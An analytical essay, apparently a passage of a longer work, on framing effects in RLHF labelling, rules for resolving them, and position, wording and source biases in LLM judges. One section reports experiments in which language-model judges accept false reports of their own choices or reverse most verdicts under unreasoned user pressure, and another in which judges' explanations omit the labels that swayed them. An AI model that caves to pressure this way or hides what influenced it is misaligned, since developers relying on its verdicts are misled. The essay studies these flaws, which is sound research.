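To correct a biased reward model, a developer needs some idea of how an unbiased one would score responses. When framing affects raters' judgements, the developer has to decide which presentations define the judgement that training should follow. The developer can't decide this from the labels alone, because several accounts of what raters really value can fit them equally well.

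Suppose the developer asks raters which answer to the drug question is better overall for the user, and the instructions tell them to consider how directly the answer gives the dose and how well it protects a careless reader. Half the raters get instructions that list directness first, and half get the same instructions with protection first. In this invented case, 70% choose the direct answer A over the cautious answer B when directness comes first, and 50% do when protection comes first. The question and the facts are the same in both versions, so the difference is a framing effect.

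### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, treat a choice as depending on a set of options and a frame. Here S denotes the set, because A already names an answer, and the choice is c(S, f). In the example, S always contains the same two answers, and f is the order of the instructions.

Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. Examples include the order of names on a ballot, the option a shop has ticked in advance, and a deadline. The frame f is therefore narrower than the context variable in the amended feedback equation, which also covers things that ought to affect a judgement. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying the idea too broadly. A matchmaker who picks different men for different women is not showing a framing effect, because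 the woman's identity changes what the matchmaker is choosing.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest separating features of an option from features of the act of choosing by considering which would stay the same if somebody else made the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The moment at which the person was asked belongs to the act of choosing. In RLHF, the policy chooses answers on the rater's behalf. The warnings in answer B belong to the option because they reach the user, whereas the order of the instructions appears only on the labelling screen.

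A developer who doesn't record the frame can lose nearly all the information in the labels. Salant and Rubinstein describe a shopper who multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it and buys the product with the highest result. Enough advertising can make the shopper buy any product, so an observer who knows only the purchases will find that each product is sometimes bought and will learn nothing about which ones the shopper values. If the observer also knew the number of advertisements for each product, they could work out the values.

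### Fixing one presentation

The simplest rule is to choose one version of the instructions and define the target as the answers raters give under it. This takes little work, and anyone who reads the specification can tell what the score means. Most developers already do this, though they usually don't present it as a choice.

The rule assumes that the chosen version is the right one, or at least that the developer is entitled to choose it. Sometimes there is good evidence for one version. For example, a display with white lines was better than one without them because the lines helped evaluators see whether a robot hand had grasped an object. *Which Way to Nudge* (Goldin, 2015) discusses "revelatory frames", contexts in which people choose what they actually prefer. But Goldin and Reck see little reason to expect any available frame to be revelatory when the effect comes from a default or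 from the order of the options. The same seems true of the drug instructions, since there is no special reason to put either directness or protection first. Putting directness first produces a 70% majority for A, while putting protection first produces a tie. A developer who chooses the order is therefore deciding how cautious the system should be, and it would be misleading to describe that decision as a finding about raters.

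### Averaging over presentations

A developer could instead pool the two versions. With equal weights, A's share is 60%.

An equal-weight average depends on how many versions of each framing the developer includes, so it isn't neutral. Suppose the developer adds three more versions that put protection first, with small differences in wording, and 50% choose A under each. The average over all five falls to 54%, though nobody has learned anything new about the answers. Bernheim and Rangel raise this objection to following whatever people choose in most situations, since anyone can add variations and a count of them therefore means little. Weighting each situation by how often people meet it doesn't solve the problem, because people may judge best in a rare situation. For example, instructions that come with the drug's official leaflet might be one version in ten and still produce the most careful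 labels.

Averaging also pulls results towards an even split. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum whose result depends on its wording. Randomising between two wordings biases the average vote towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority. In the drug case, suppose that 50% of raters would choose A under either version, 30% would choose B under either, and 20% would follow the instructions. An equal average splits the followers evenly, so A gets 60% and B gets 40%. In RLHF the size of the majority determines the gap in scores, so this bias affects every pair, not just the close ones. Splitting the followers evenly is fair if they have no preference, but it hides their preference if most of them favour one answer.

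### Keeping only what every presentation supports

Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available, under any frame. Where choices conflict, their criterion leaves the options unranked. They prove that the resulting rankings never form a cycle, and that any criterion that ranks more pairs will sometimes imply that a person should have picked something else.

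The proof that rules out circles requires data on choices from larger sets as well as from pairs. With pairs alone, someone could choose A over B, B over C and C over A. RLHF mostly collects pairs, so a developer would have to prevent circles another way, for example by fitting a separate reward model for each presentation and ranking one answer above another only if it scores higher in all of them.

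The criterion applies to one person at a time. In the drug case, it ranks A above B for half the raters, ranks B above A for 30%, and leaves the pair unranked for the followers. It gives no strict ranking when applied to the majority, because A wins under one version and ties under the other. If the developer had used "helpful" and "safer" as two ways of asking about overall quality, the majority would have reversed between the two wordings, and the pair would again be unranked. An answer that gave ten times the correct dose would presumably lose under every version, so the criterion would still rank it last.

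A rule that accepts a ranking only when every version of a question supports it is likely to leave gaps where a developer most wants guidance. Each additional version can remove rankings but not add them, so one odd wording may eliminate a conclusion that twenty sensible ones support. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude some situations, but the analyst needs a reason for each exclusion.

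If the pair is left out of the training data, the reward model will still score both answers according to what it learned from other pairs. If short answers usually won those, A will score higher. Forcing the two scores to be equal is no more neutral, because the policy then keeps whatever odds the starting model gave to A and B, and the system's level of caution would depend on text from the internet.

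Agreement across presentations does not show that a judgement is right. Raters who don't know the correct dose of a drug, for example, might approve a confident wrong answer under every version of the instructions. Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about treating choices as a guide to well-being even when a consistent ranking explains them.

### Inferring from people who answer consistently

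The half of raters who would choose A under either version and the 30% who would choose B are hard to find, since each rater normally sees one version. Goldin and Reck show how to count them without identifying any of them. Their method needs four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what anyone prefers.
- Chance decides who sees which version.
- People who would choose the same option under both versions prefer that option.
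- The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from everyone else.

The counting works as it did for "helpful" and "safer". The 50% who choose A with protection first, and the 30% who choose B with directness first, go against the lean of the instructions and would choose the same under either version. The remaining 20% follow the instructions. Among the consistent raters, A's share is

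0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30) = 62.5%.

Someone who thinks the followers have no preference worth respecting can end the analysis there. Ghafouri and colleagues take roughly this view of non-attitudes. Extending the 62.5% to all raters requires assuming that the followers prefer A as often as the consistent raters do. Without that assumption, the developer knows only that the share of all raters who prefer A is between 50%, if none of the followers do, and 70%, if all of them do.

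Goldin and Reck expect the further assumption to fail in many settings, partly because people with more at stake are harder to sway. If the raters who favour B have seen an overdose and feel strongly, few of them will follow the instructions, and most of the raters who do follow them will mildly prefer A.

Their own data come from a large American firm that changed how employees joined its pension plan. Enrolment was 49.1% when new employees had to sign up and 85.9% when the firm enrolled them unless they objected. By the same arithmetic, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of these preferred to enrol. But groups with a larger share of consistent employees also tended to favour enrolling more, which suggests that the inconsistent employees favoured it less. The estimate for the whole workforce is about 75% after adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, and about 69% under a model in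 which people keep the default when they have little to gain by leaving it. All three figures support the conclusion that most employees wanted a pension, but the size of that majority matters more to someone training a policy that exaggerates small differences than to a pension manager.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody resists the frame. Suppose 10% of raters suspect that the instructions are steering them and do the opposite. The same labels would then imply that 40% consistently choose A, 20% consistently choose B and 30% follow the instructions, so A's true share among consistent raters is about 67%. If there is no limit on the number of contrary raters, the labels are compatible with A's true share of the whole pool being anywhere from 20% to 100%.

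Random noise causes a similar problem. If every rater were alike and chose A with a probability of 70% under one version and 50% under the other, there would be no consistent raters to learn from, but the formula would still give 62.5%. Such noise is a realistic concern in RLHF. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who judged the same pairs three days apart repeated their preference only 68% of the time. Asking each rater more than once would help, although Goldin and Reck point out that the order in which people see two frames can affect their answers.

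The last column below shows A's share of the trained policy's A and B answers, assuming the starting model gives both equally often and τ is 0.5.

| Rule | Raters counted as preferring A | Gap in score | Policy giving A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version with directness first | 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
| Fix the version with protection first | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Average the two equally | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
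| Keep only what both versions support | No ranking | Undefined | Depends on how the developer fills the gap |
| Extend the consistent raters' share to everyone | 62.5% | 0.51 | 74% |

### What the label is for

None of these rules is best for every label, because developers use labels for different purposes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may give evidence about a fact or the views of a community. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave even if the designers disagree. Coyne does not discuss the four rules, but a label's purpose largely determines which one to use.

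**Extending the designers' judgement.** Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Fixing one presentation makes sense in this case. The designers can judge a few hundred pairs themselves and keep the version of the instructions that brings raters' verdicts closest to their own. If the designers' own verdicts change with the order of the instructions, they have to settle on which verdicts they stand by before anyone can extend their judgement.

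When raters are giving evidence about a fact, the best presentation is the one that produces the most accurate labels on cases with known answers. If pharmacists catch 90% of wrong doses with a reference table on the screen and 60% without it, the developer should show the table. Averaging the labels from the two displays, or acting only when they match, would only add errors.

When feedback is meant to give evidence about a community's views, Coyne recommends using a representative pool of raters and recording the percentage on each side rather than a single verdict. Goldin and Reck's range suits this purpose. For the drug labels, "between 50% and 70% prefer A" is a more honest report than 62.5%, unless the developer has evidence about the followers.

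**Exercising authority.** Coyne considers it inconsistent to give raters authority but select or train them to agree with the designers, since their authority depends on their independence. Control over the wording raises the same problem. If the order of two considerations moves the vote by 20 points, whoever sets the order holds part of the power that the raters are supposed to have. The representatives could set the wording themselves, or the developer could treat a vote as binding only if the majority holds under every admitted version, and send the rest back for discussion. Bernheim and Rangel's gaps are less of a drawback here, because somebody has the authority to fill them.

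The wording also indicates which of these jobs raters are doing. In Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the designers' view, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" asks for knowledge, and a question about whether the system should be able to produce an output asks for a decision. These are different questions, so a difference in their answers is not a framing effect. But many instructions don't specify the job. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that they could tell whether to apply the company's standards, their community's or their own. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters so often disagree. It could also explain some apparent framing effects, if a small change in wording leads raters to take on a different job.

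Coyne's main recommendation is to split a judgement into parts and collect each part in the way that suits it. In the drug example, the correct dose is a question of fact. Coyne assigns medication doses to the evidence role because designers know no more about them than raters do. This is a reason to hire pharmacists, since ordinary crowd workers know no more about doses than designers do. The tone of the answer can follow the designers' taste, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product addresses people.

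How much caution to show is a harder question. Part of it is factual, since someone could measure how often users misread a dose and whether a warning helps. The rest is a trade-off between a careful user's convenience and a careless user's safety, on which reasonable people still disagree. Coyne thinks that when no independent standard settles a question, raters can extend the designers' judgement or exercise authority, but cannot give evidence, because there is nothing for it to be evidence of. The 20-point effect of the instructions probably mostly concerns this trade-off. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a "true" percentage, and the developer has to decide who should make the trade-off.

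A judgement split into parts must still be combined into one score. Coyne accepts this, and replies that choosing the weights raises the same question of whose judgement should count. Coyne also warns against claiming that raters made a decision that the designers controlled, and compares this to what other philosophers call "agency laundering". One example would be a developer who lists directness first, collects a 70% majority and announces that people prefer direct answers.

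### Is informed, unhurried judgement special?

A natural reply is that the target should be what raters would say if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. A similar idea appears in the debate over nudges, policies that steer people's choices without restricting them. Defenders say nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. In *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asks whether this refers to people's actual judgements, which may be uninformed or biased, or to the ones they would make with full information and no bias. Robert Sugden objects that appealing to hidden preferences of the second kind is plainly paternalistic, though Sunstein disagrees.

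The economist Woodford compares such appeals to John Rawls's idea of choosing social arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance". As Woodford describes it, Rawls's theory relies on what the analyst concludes people would choose there, rather than on what they agree to in real life. In RLHF the analyst is usually the developer, which has its own interests. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the ability to correct feedback could be used to remove inconvenient feedback. For example, a company that finds warnings bad for business might decide that everyone who chose B was poorly informed.

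Bernheim and Rangel offer a more limited test that is harder to abuse. They would set aside a choice if there is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that the person misunderstood the options. Their examples include American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. In the drug case, the test would exclude a rater who misread 400 mg as 40 mg, but not one who understood both answers and chose B because the instructions mentioned protection first. The critique of the inner rational agent applies to the second rater, who may have no deeper preference beneath that choice.

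Asking raters which version of the instructions they trust more does not by itself settle which version should count. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice between choice situations is simply another choice situation. The question to raters also has its own presentation, and we would need a reason to treat the answer as decisive.

The effect of time to think can at least be tested. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that changes how easily people are swayed without changing what they prefer. Suppose the 70% and 50% came from hurried raters, and that the figures are 60% and 55% when raters have more time. The share who consistently choose A then grows from 50% to 55%, and the share who consistently choose B grows from 30% to 40%. So of the 15% of raters who stopped following the instructions, a third prefer A and two-thirds prefer B. Assuming that 62.5% of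 them prefer A, as among the consistent hurried raters, would have been a large overestimate.

This calculation assumes that extra time only removes a distortion. But raters who think for longer might dwell on rare accidents and come to want more caution, in which case time has changed their preference. Goldin and Reck note that a setting without framing effects can provide a check. If extra time changes raters' choices even on pairs of answers where the order of the instructions makes no difference, then it has some effect besides protecting them from the instructions.

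Being calm can also bias raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that raters under strain will favour quick comfort, which is a reason to prefer rested ones. However, the person asking about the dose may be in pain at two in the morning. Bernheim and Rangel mention the possibility that people appreciate their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete. A rested rater might underestimate how much a paragraph of warnings hinders that user.

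Informed judgement therefore has a strong claim to count on questions of fact, because a developer can show that it is more accurate. On the trade-off that remains, information rules out answers based on mistakes, but it still has to be presented to the rater in some wording and order. Someone has to choose between "one user in 1,000 comes to harm" and "999 users in 1,000 come to no harm", and decide whether to put that sentence before or after the one about people who need the dose quickly.

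## Changing the interface, the raters or the judge

A developer who has decided what labels should measure can try to make them measure it more accurately by redesigning the interface, training the raters or having a language model do the labeling. These changes often make labels more consistent, which is easy to check. It is harder to establish whether they make labels more accurate.

### Two ways to judge a short drive

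In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to get people to choose as the preference model assumes. Researchers who find that people don't choose this way usually look for a better model instead.

They worked mainly with two preference models for clips of behaviour. In the partial return model, raters add up the rewards within each clip, while in the regret model, raters judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible play.

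Their example is a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. Suppose a car starts five moves from the goal. In the direct clip, it drives three moves towards the goal and finds no coins. In the detour clip, it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins.

The direct clip has a partial return of −3, and the detour has −3 + 2 = −1. Under the partial-return model, the chance that a rater prefers the detour is

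σ(−1 − (−3)) = σ(2) ≈ 88%.

Regret also counts what the car can still achieve:

regret = best total from the start − (points in the clip + best total from where the clip ends).

The best total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. After the direct clip, the car is two moves from the goal and can still earn 48, so the regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. After the detour, it is eight moves away and can still earn 42, so the regret is 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4. Under the regret model, the chance that a rater prefers the direct clip is σ(4 − 0) ≈ 98%.

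Two raters who value coins and goals identically can therefore make opposite choices. If raters judge clips by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the reward model will wrongly learn that the direct clip contained more reward than the detour.

The distinction mostly disappears when a chatbot gives a single answer, because the clip is then the whole task.

### Showing a number, training raters or changing the question

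Participants learned the rules and point values of a delivery game by playing it, then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Because the researchers had set the point values, they could calculate which clip each preference model favoured and count how often participants chose it.

In the first experiment, all participants answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" One group of 39 saw each clip with its score, and another group of 43 saw each clip with its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". A control group of 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.

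The second experiment had 10 people per group. The researchers taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret, and gave both groups practice comparisons with feedback. They also matched the question to the training, asking the partial-return group "Which path has the highest score so far?" and asking the regret group for the path with the "biggest possible final score". They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?"

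The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers were steering towards that model. It includes a follow-up in which 10 people per group trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different point values.

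| What changed | Partial-return model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the number and training people on the same game both had clear effects (p < 0.01 for each model). Showing the number is only a proof of concept, because calculating it requires the true reward, and a developer who had the true reward would not need raters.

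Training raters is practical, but "Which path has the highest score so far?" has a correct answer that they can calculate, so their answer doesn't show the developer which path they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked trainees how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. So the partial-return group produced labels that fitted the model well despite having real doubts about the rule.

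In the space game, training still moved people's choices towards the partial return model but not towards the regret model. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group found it harder to stay focused. The control group's choices also already fitted the regret model fairly well, so training had less room to improve the fit.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The wording "immediate outcomes" raised the partial-return model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points (p = 0.016), while "better decision-making" made no detectable difference. The result is fragile. The researchers discarded data from 33 of 60 participants who failed comprehension or attention checks, and they stopped at nine per group because they couldn't find a tenth suitable person for the regret group. Their statistical test treats each label as independent, although each person gave up to 50, so one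 or two unusual people could account for much of the shift.

Nor is all of the shift necessarily a framing effect, since a question about immediate outcomes is narrower than one about overall preference.

A further experiment, with 10 people per group, added tunnels that drop the car at a random exit. These make the regret model differ from a third model, change in expected return. Driving into a tunnel far from the goal is a good decision, so it has no regret even if the car comes out somewhere worse. Under change in expected return, the bad exit lowers the clip's score. The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would steer people towards this third model. The question had no detectable effect in that direction (p = 0.88), but it made choices fit the regret model better (p < 0.01). The question meant to favour regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?",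 again had no detectable effect on how well choices fitted the regret model.

The researchers had picked the decision-making question by a ranked-choice vote among themselves. If specialists in preference models can't predict a wording's effect in a simple game, a developer should not expect to predict it for medical advice and has to test the wording first.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies on the labels and counted how many came close to the best possible play. Most of the interventions increased that number, including the change of question in the original game. The exception was training raters to use partial return in the delivery game. Their labels fitted the partial-return model well, but the policies did poorly, probably because the clips rarely showed the car reaching the goal early. Policies improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons with such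 clips.

### Whether the training changes values

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people turn their values into choices without changing the values themselves. This is a reasonable description of the game, because the rules fix what a coin is worth and participants have little reason to bring their own views. The researchers also considered whether the training had merely taught people the rules better. If so, the labels should have fitted both models better, but each intervention mainly improved the fit to its own target model.

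An ordinary labelling task has no table of true point values. Suppose a developer trains raters to judge answers about a drug dose by how immediately useful they are, and the raters switch from preferring the cautious answer to preferring the direct one. They may care about careless users as much as before but leave them out of the judgment as instructed, or the training may have persuaded them that careless users matter less. The labels would be the same in both cases, and the reward model would predict new labels from these raters equally well. If raters form their preferences while answering, there may be no earlier valuation for the training to preserve.

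The results also suggest that a developer could take a simpler approach and switch to the regret model without trying to change how raters choose. In all four rows of the table, the control group's choices fitted the regret model better than the partial-return model. However, the regret model is harder to fit, because the software has to keep re-estimating the best possible play as its estimate of the reward changes.

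Developers could also collect both kinds of label and keep them separate, since each is useful if they know which question produced it. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' lottery example, a partial-return label records that winning is better than losing, while a regret label records that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Measuring the effect of a presentation

Repeating a question can help sort labels into the four types that Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish, from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A developer can measure the effect of a rewording by repeating some items exactly and rewording others. If raters change 20% of their answers on exact repeats and 30% on reworded items, the new wording accounts for roughly the extra 10 percentage points.

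To find out whether a wording pushes raters in one direction, the developer doesn't need repeats at all. The software can choose between two wordings at random for each comparison, and the developer can then compare how often raters pick the more cautious answer. With 5,000 independent labels under each wording, the standard error of the difference is at most

√(0.25 / 5,000 + 0.25 / 5,000) = 0.01,

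or one percentage point, so a shift of three points would stand out. Labels from the same person are not fully independent, and a real trial would need somewhat more of them. It would still use ordinary labelling work that the developer was going to pay for anyway.

The choice of rewording affects what the trial can prove. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which tests language models on moral dilemmas, points out that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if readers could legitimately interpret them differently. It therefore pairs each proposal with its negation, so that the coherent pattern of answers is known in advance. A developer could do the same by asking "Does the answer state the maximum dose?" and "Does the answer leave out the maximum dose?" A rater who says yes to both has made a mistake. But this method works only when the two questions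 are exact opposites, so it doesn't apply to replacing "helpful" with "useful", where logic doesn't determine how the answers should relate.

Counterbalancing is the easiest precaution, but it still shrinks the fitted gap unless the developer records the order and corrects for it. *DIAL* (2026), which corrects the verdicts of LLM judges, describes how to add display order to the Bradley–Terry model as a separate variable. It notes that the design of the comparisons determines what this model can identify, so recording the order doesn't help if the newest system's answer is always on the left.

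None of these checks covers changes in the rater over a shift or a month. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who suspect that distressing work leads raters to favour quick comfort, propose an audit for such changes. They define rater state as a person's mood, attention and self-regulation while labelling. Companies rarely record it, so the audit relies on indirect signs, such as the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work, the length of the session and the gaps between judgements. The analyst then checks whether the labels drift with these signs, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions. If the labels are then stable, the hypothesis loses support.

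Outsiders can't see such records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a test of finished models. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, with at least five answers to each. One of its measures is

(comforting moves + 1) / (redirecting moves + 1),

where a redirecting move offers resources or a way to cope. An answer with three sentences of comfort and one suggestion scores 4 / 2 = 2. The hypothesis predicts high scores on the distress prompts and ordinary ones on neutral prompts.

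The audit is still a proposal, and its September 2026 revision reports no rater data. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model to test whether the measures are reliable. Even a clear result would not show that strained raters were the cause, since a company may want its product to sound warm. Establishing the cause would require records of individual raters or a controlled experiment. There is a good case for limiting distressing work without waiting for either, because the evidence that such work harms people is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their labels.

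### Recording and disclosing the design

The labelling software already has most of the information a later analyst would want: the version of the question and instructions, the order of the answers, the response options, the time and a code for the rater. Saving this with each label takes almost no effort and, if the presentation varied, lets the developer look for framing effects that nobody suspected when the work began.

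Survey researchers have long kept records of this kind. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), teaching material on survey methods, applies the field's standard list of errors to labelling. For example, the concern that a question may not measure the intended concept becomes a concern that a label may not reflect it.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. They concentrate on how companies select and instruct raters. They find that current RLHF pipelines fall short as surveys on whether the questions measure the intended concept, which population the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. They also find that the pipelines build content moderation rules deep into the system,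 where outsiders can hardly examine them. After reading OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, they conclude that current disclosure is too limited for a meaningful outside evaluation.

A company that uses raters to apply its own rules is setting policy for its users, as in content moderation, and those users have an interest in knowing the policy. This answers a developer who might object that it never meant to run a survey, and that raters whose job is to extend the designers' own judgement don't need to represent anyone, so survey standards for sampling don't apply.

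Disclosure would let other researchers show the same examples to new raters under a different wording and measure the difference, though it wouldn't remove any framing effect. It would also make it harder for a company to claim that the public wanted a result its instructions had produced.

### Written criteria

Rubrics may have the same problem, because a rubric also has a wording and an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight language models as judges. Each judge read one answer and a list of five scores with descriptions, then picked the score that fitted best. The researchers repeated this with ten orderings of the list, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time.

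When scoring a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option listed 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Developers normally list scores from lowest to highest, so a judge that favours the last position will tend to give higher scores.

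A judge that is equally generous to every answer would still rank them correctly, but Xu and colleagues found that changing the order of the rubric changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. Many of these cases were probably close, and average agreement with human scores often hardly changed. But policy training depends on these close cases, because it repeatedly compares the scores of similar answers to the same prompt. When the judges scored several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

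The remedy needs only a few random orderings, and averaging over them worked about as well as balancing the orderings exactly. For the judges that benefited, three orderings achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with people that ten achieved, and five achieved about 85%. Judges with little bias improved only slightly. Reordering also doesn't change the rubric's content, so it can't add an item the developer forgot to list, such as a warning about overdoses.

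### Language models as judges

LLM judges don't get tired and can read the same pair in both orders without remembering the first reading, but they can still have strong position effects. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on balanced pairs and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Reasoning models and leading models generally did better than small, cheap ones, but of the three reasoning models expected to stay below 5 points, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

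*BayesJudge* (2026) found similar differences in October when it swapped the order of pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in only 142 cases, and it leaned much less towards the second position.

Some setups show hardly any position effect. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at a time, and the answer in each position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The researchers randomised the order anyway. Since the size and direction of the effect vary so much between judges, a developer should test the judge and prompt that will produce the labels.

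The wording of a judge's prompt may also affect its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared a prompt that began "You are an impartial judge" with one that began "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". The majority verdict changed on several of ten questions. The second prompt also asked the judge to work step by step, so the change may not be due to wording alone. Ten questions are also too few to estimate how often verdicts change.

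An answer's stated source can also sway a judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labeled one answer as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin. Swapping the labels changed the judges' choices by up to 18 percentage points. The labels were arbitrary, so they were not evidence of quality, as true labels could be. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned them, so a developer who checked for bias by reading the explanations would have missed it.

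### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu, who showed people replies they had rejected as though they had chosen them, ran a related test on fifteen language models from eight companies. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies from the Anthropic dataset and explained its choices. The next message varied:

- In the false-report version, it calmly congratulated the model on preferring the reply that it had in fact rejected, and asked for more detail.
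- In the pressure version, it reported the choice correctly, but said that the other reply was "much better" and added "I think you should reconsider."
- In the control version, it reported the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the false report, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Under pressure, however, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. That figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed the false report with the pressure for the other two.

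Unlike the human participants, the models could reread their earlier choice, which stayed in the conversation, and use it to correct a false report. Wu tested how much this mattered by having the models give only a letter, A or B, without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false report 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although its letter was still in the conversation. Three other models also became significantly worse, while six remained almost perfect. Some models seem to notice the contradiction only when the conversation also includes their own arguments.

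The message gave no reasons and always favored the reply the model had rejected, so if a judge reverses nine verdicts in ten after reading it, its final verdicts mostly reflect the other party's opinion. Some reversals can still be reasonable, because a colleague's view that the other answer is much better may count as evidence, especially on a close pair.

Most automated labelling uses a single message and nobody argues with the judge afterwards, so 91.4% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The finding matters more when the material being judged already contains someone's opinion. A user who writes "I'm sure 400 mg is fine" may influence the judge as well as the chatbot. A developer who questions a judge's verdicts could also replace good ones with their own guesses. Wu tested fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer or larger models may be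 harder to sway.

### What replacing the raters changes

With an LLM judge, a developer can afford to run each comparison in two orders and under five wordings, because this takes only ten short calls. Collecting ten human judgements of every pair would be far too expensive. The developer would see which of the LLM's verdicts depend on the presentation, but would still need a rule for choosing among the presentations or combining them.

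Using a single model as the judge also concentrates errors, because any quirk in how it reads the question affects the whole dataset. Human raters who see the same screen still differ in how they read the question. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list position effects and a preference for the judge's own outputs among the known biases of AI feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that a judge can pass its style on to the model it trains. If GPT-4o had learned from its human raters to offer quick comfort, a model trained on its verdicts could learn the same habit without any feedback from those raters.

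Developers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with a sample of human labels. The comparison is informative only if the raters and the judge were given the same question. If the raters were asked "Which answer is safer?" and the judge was prompted to pick the more helpful one, their verdicts on two answers about a drug dose may differ even though both verdicts are correct.
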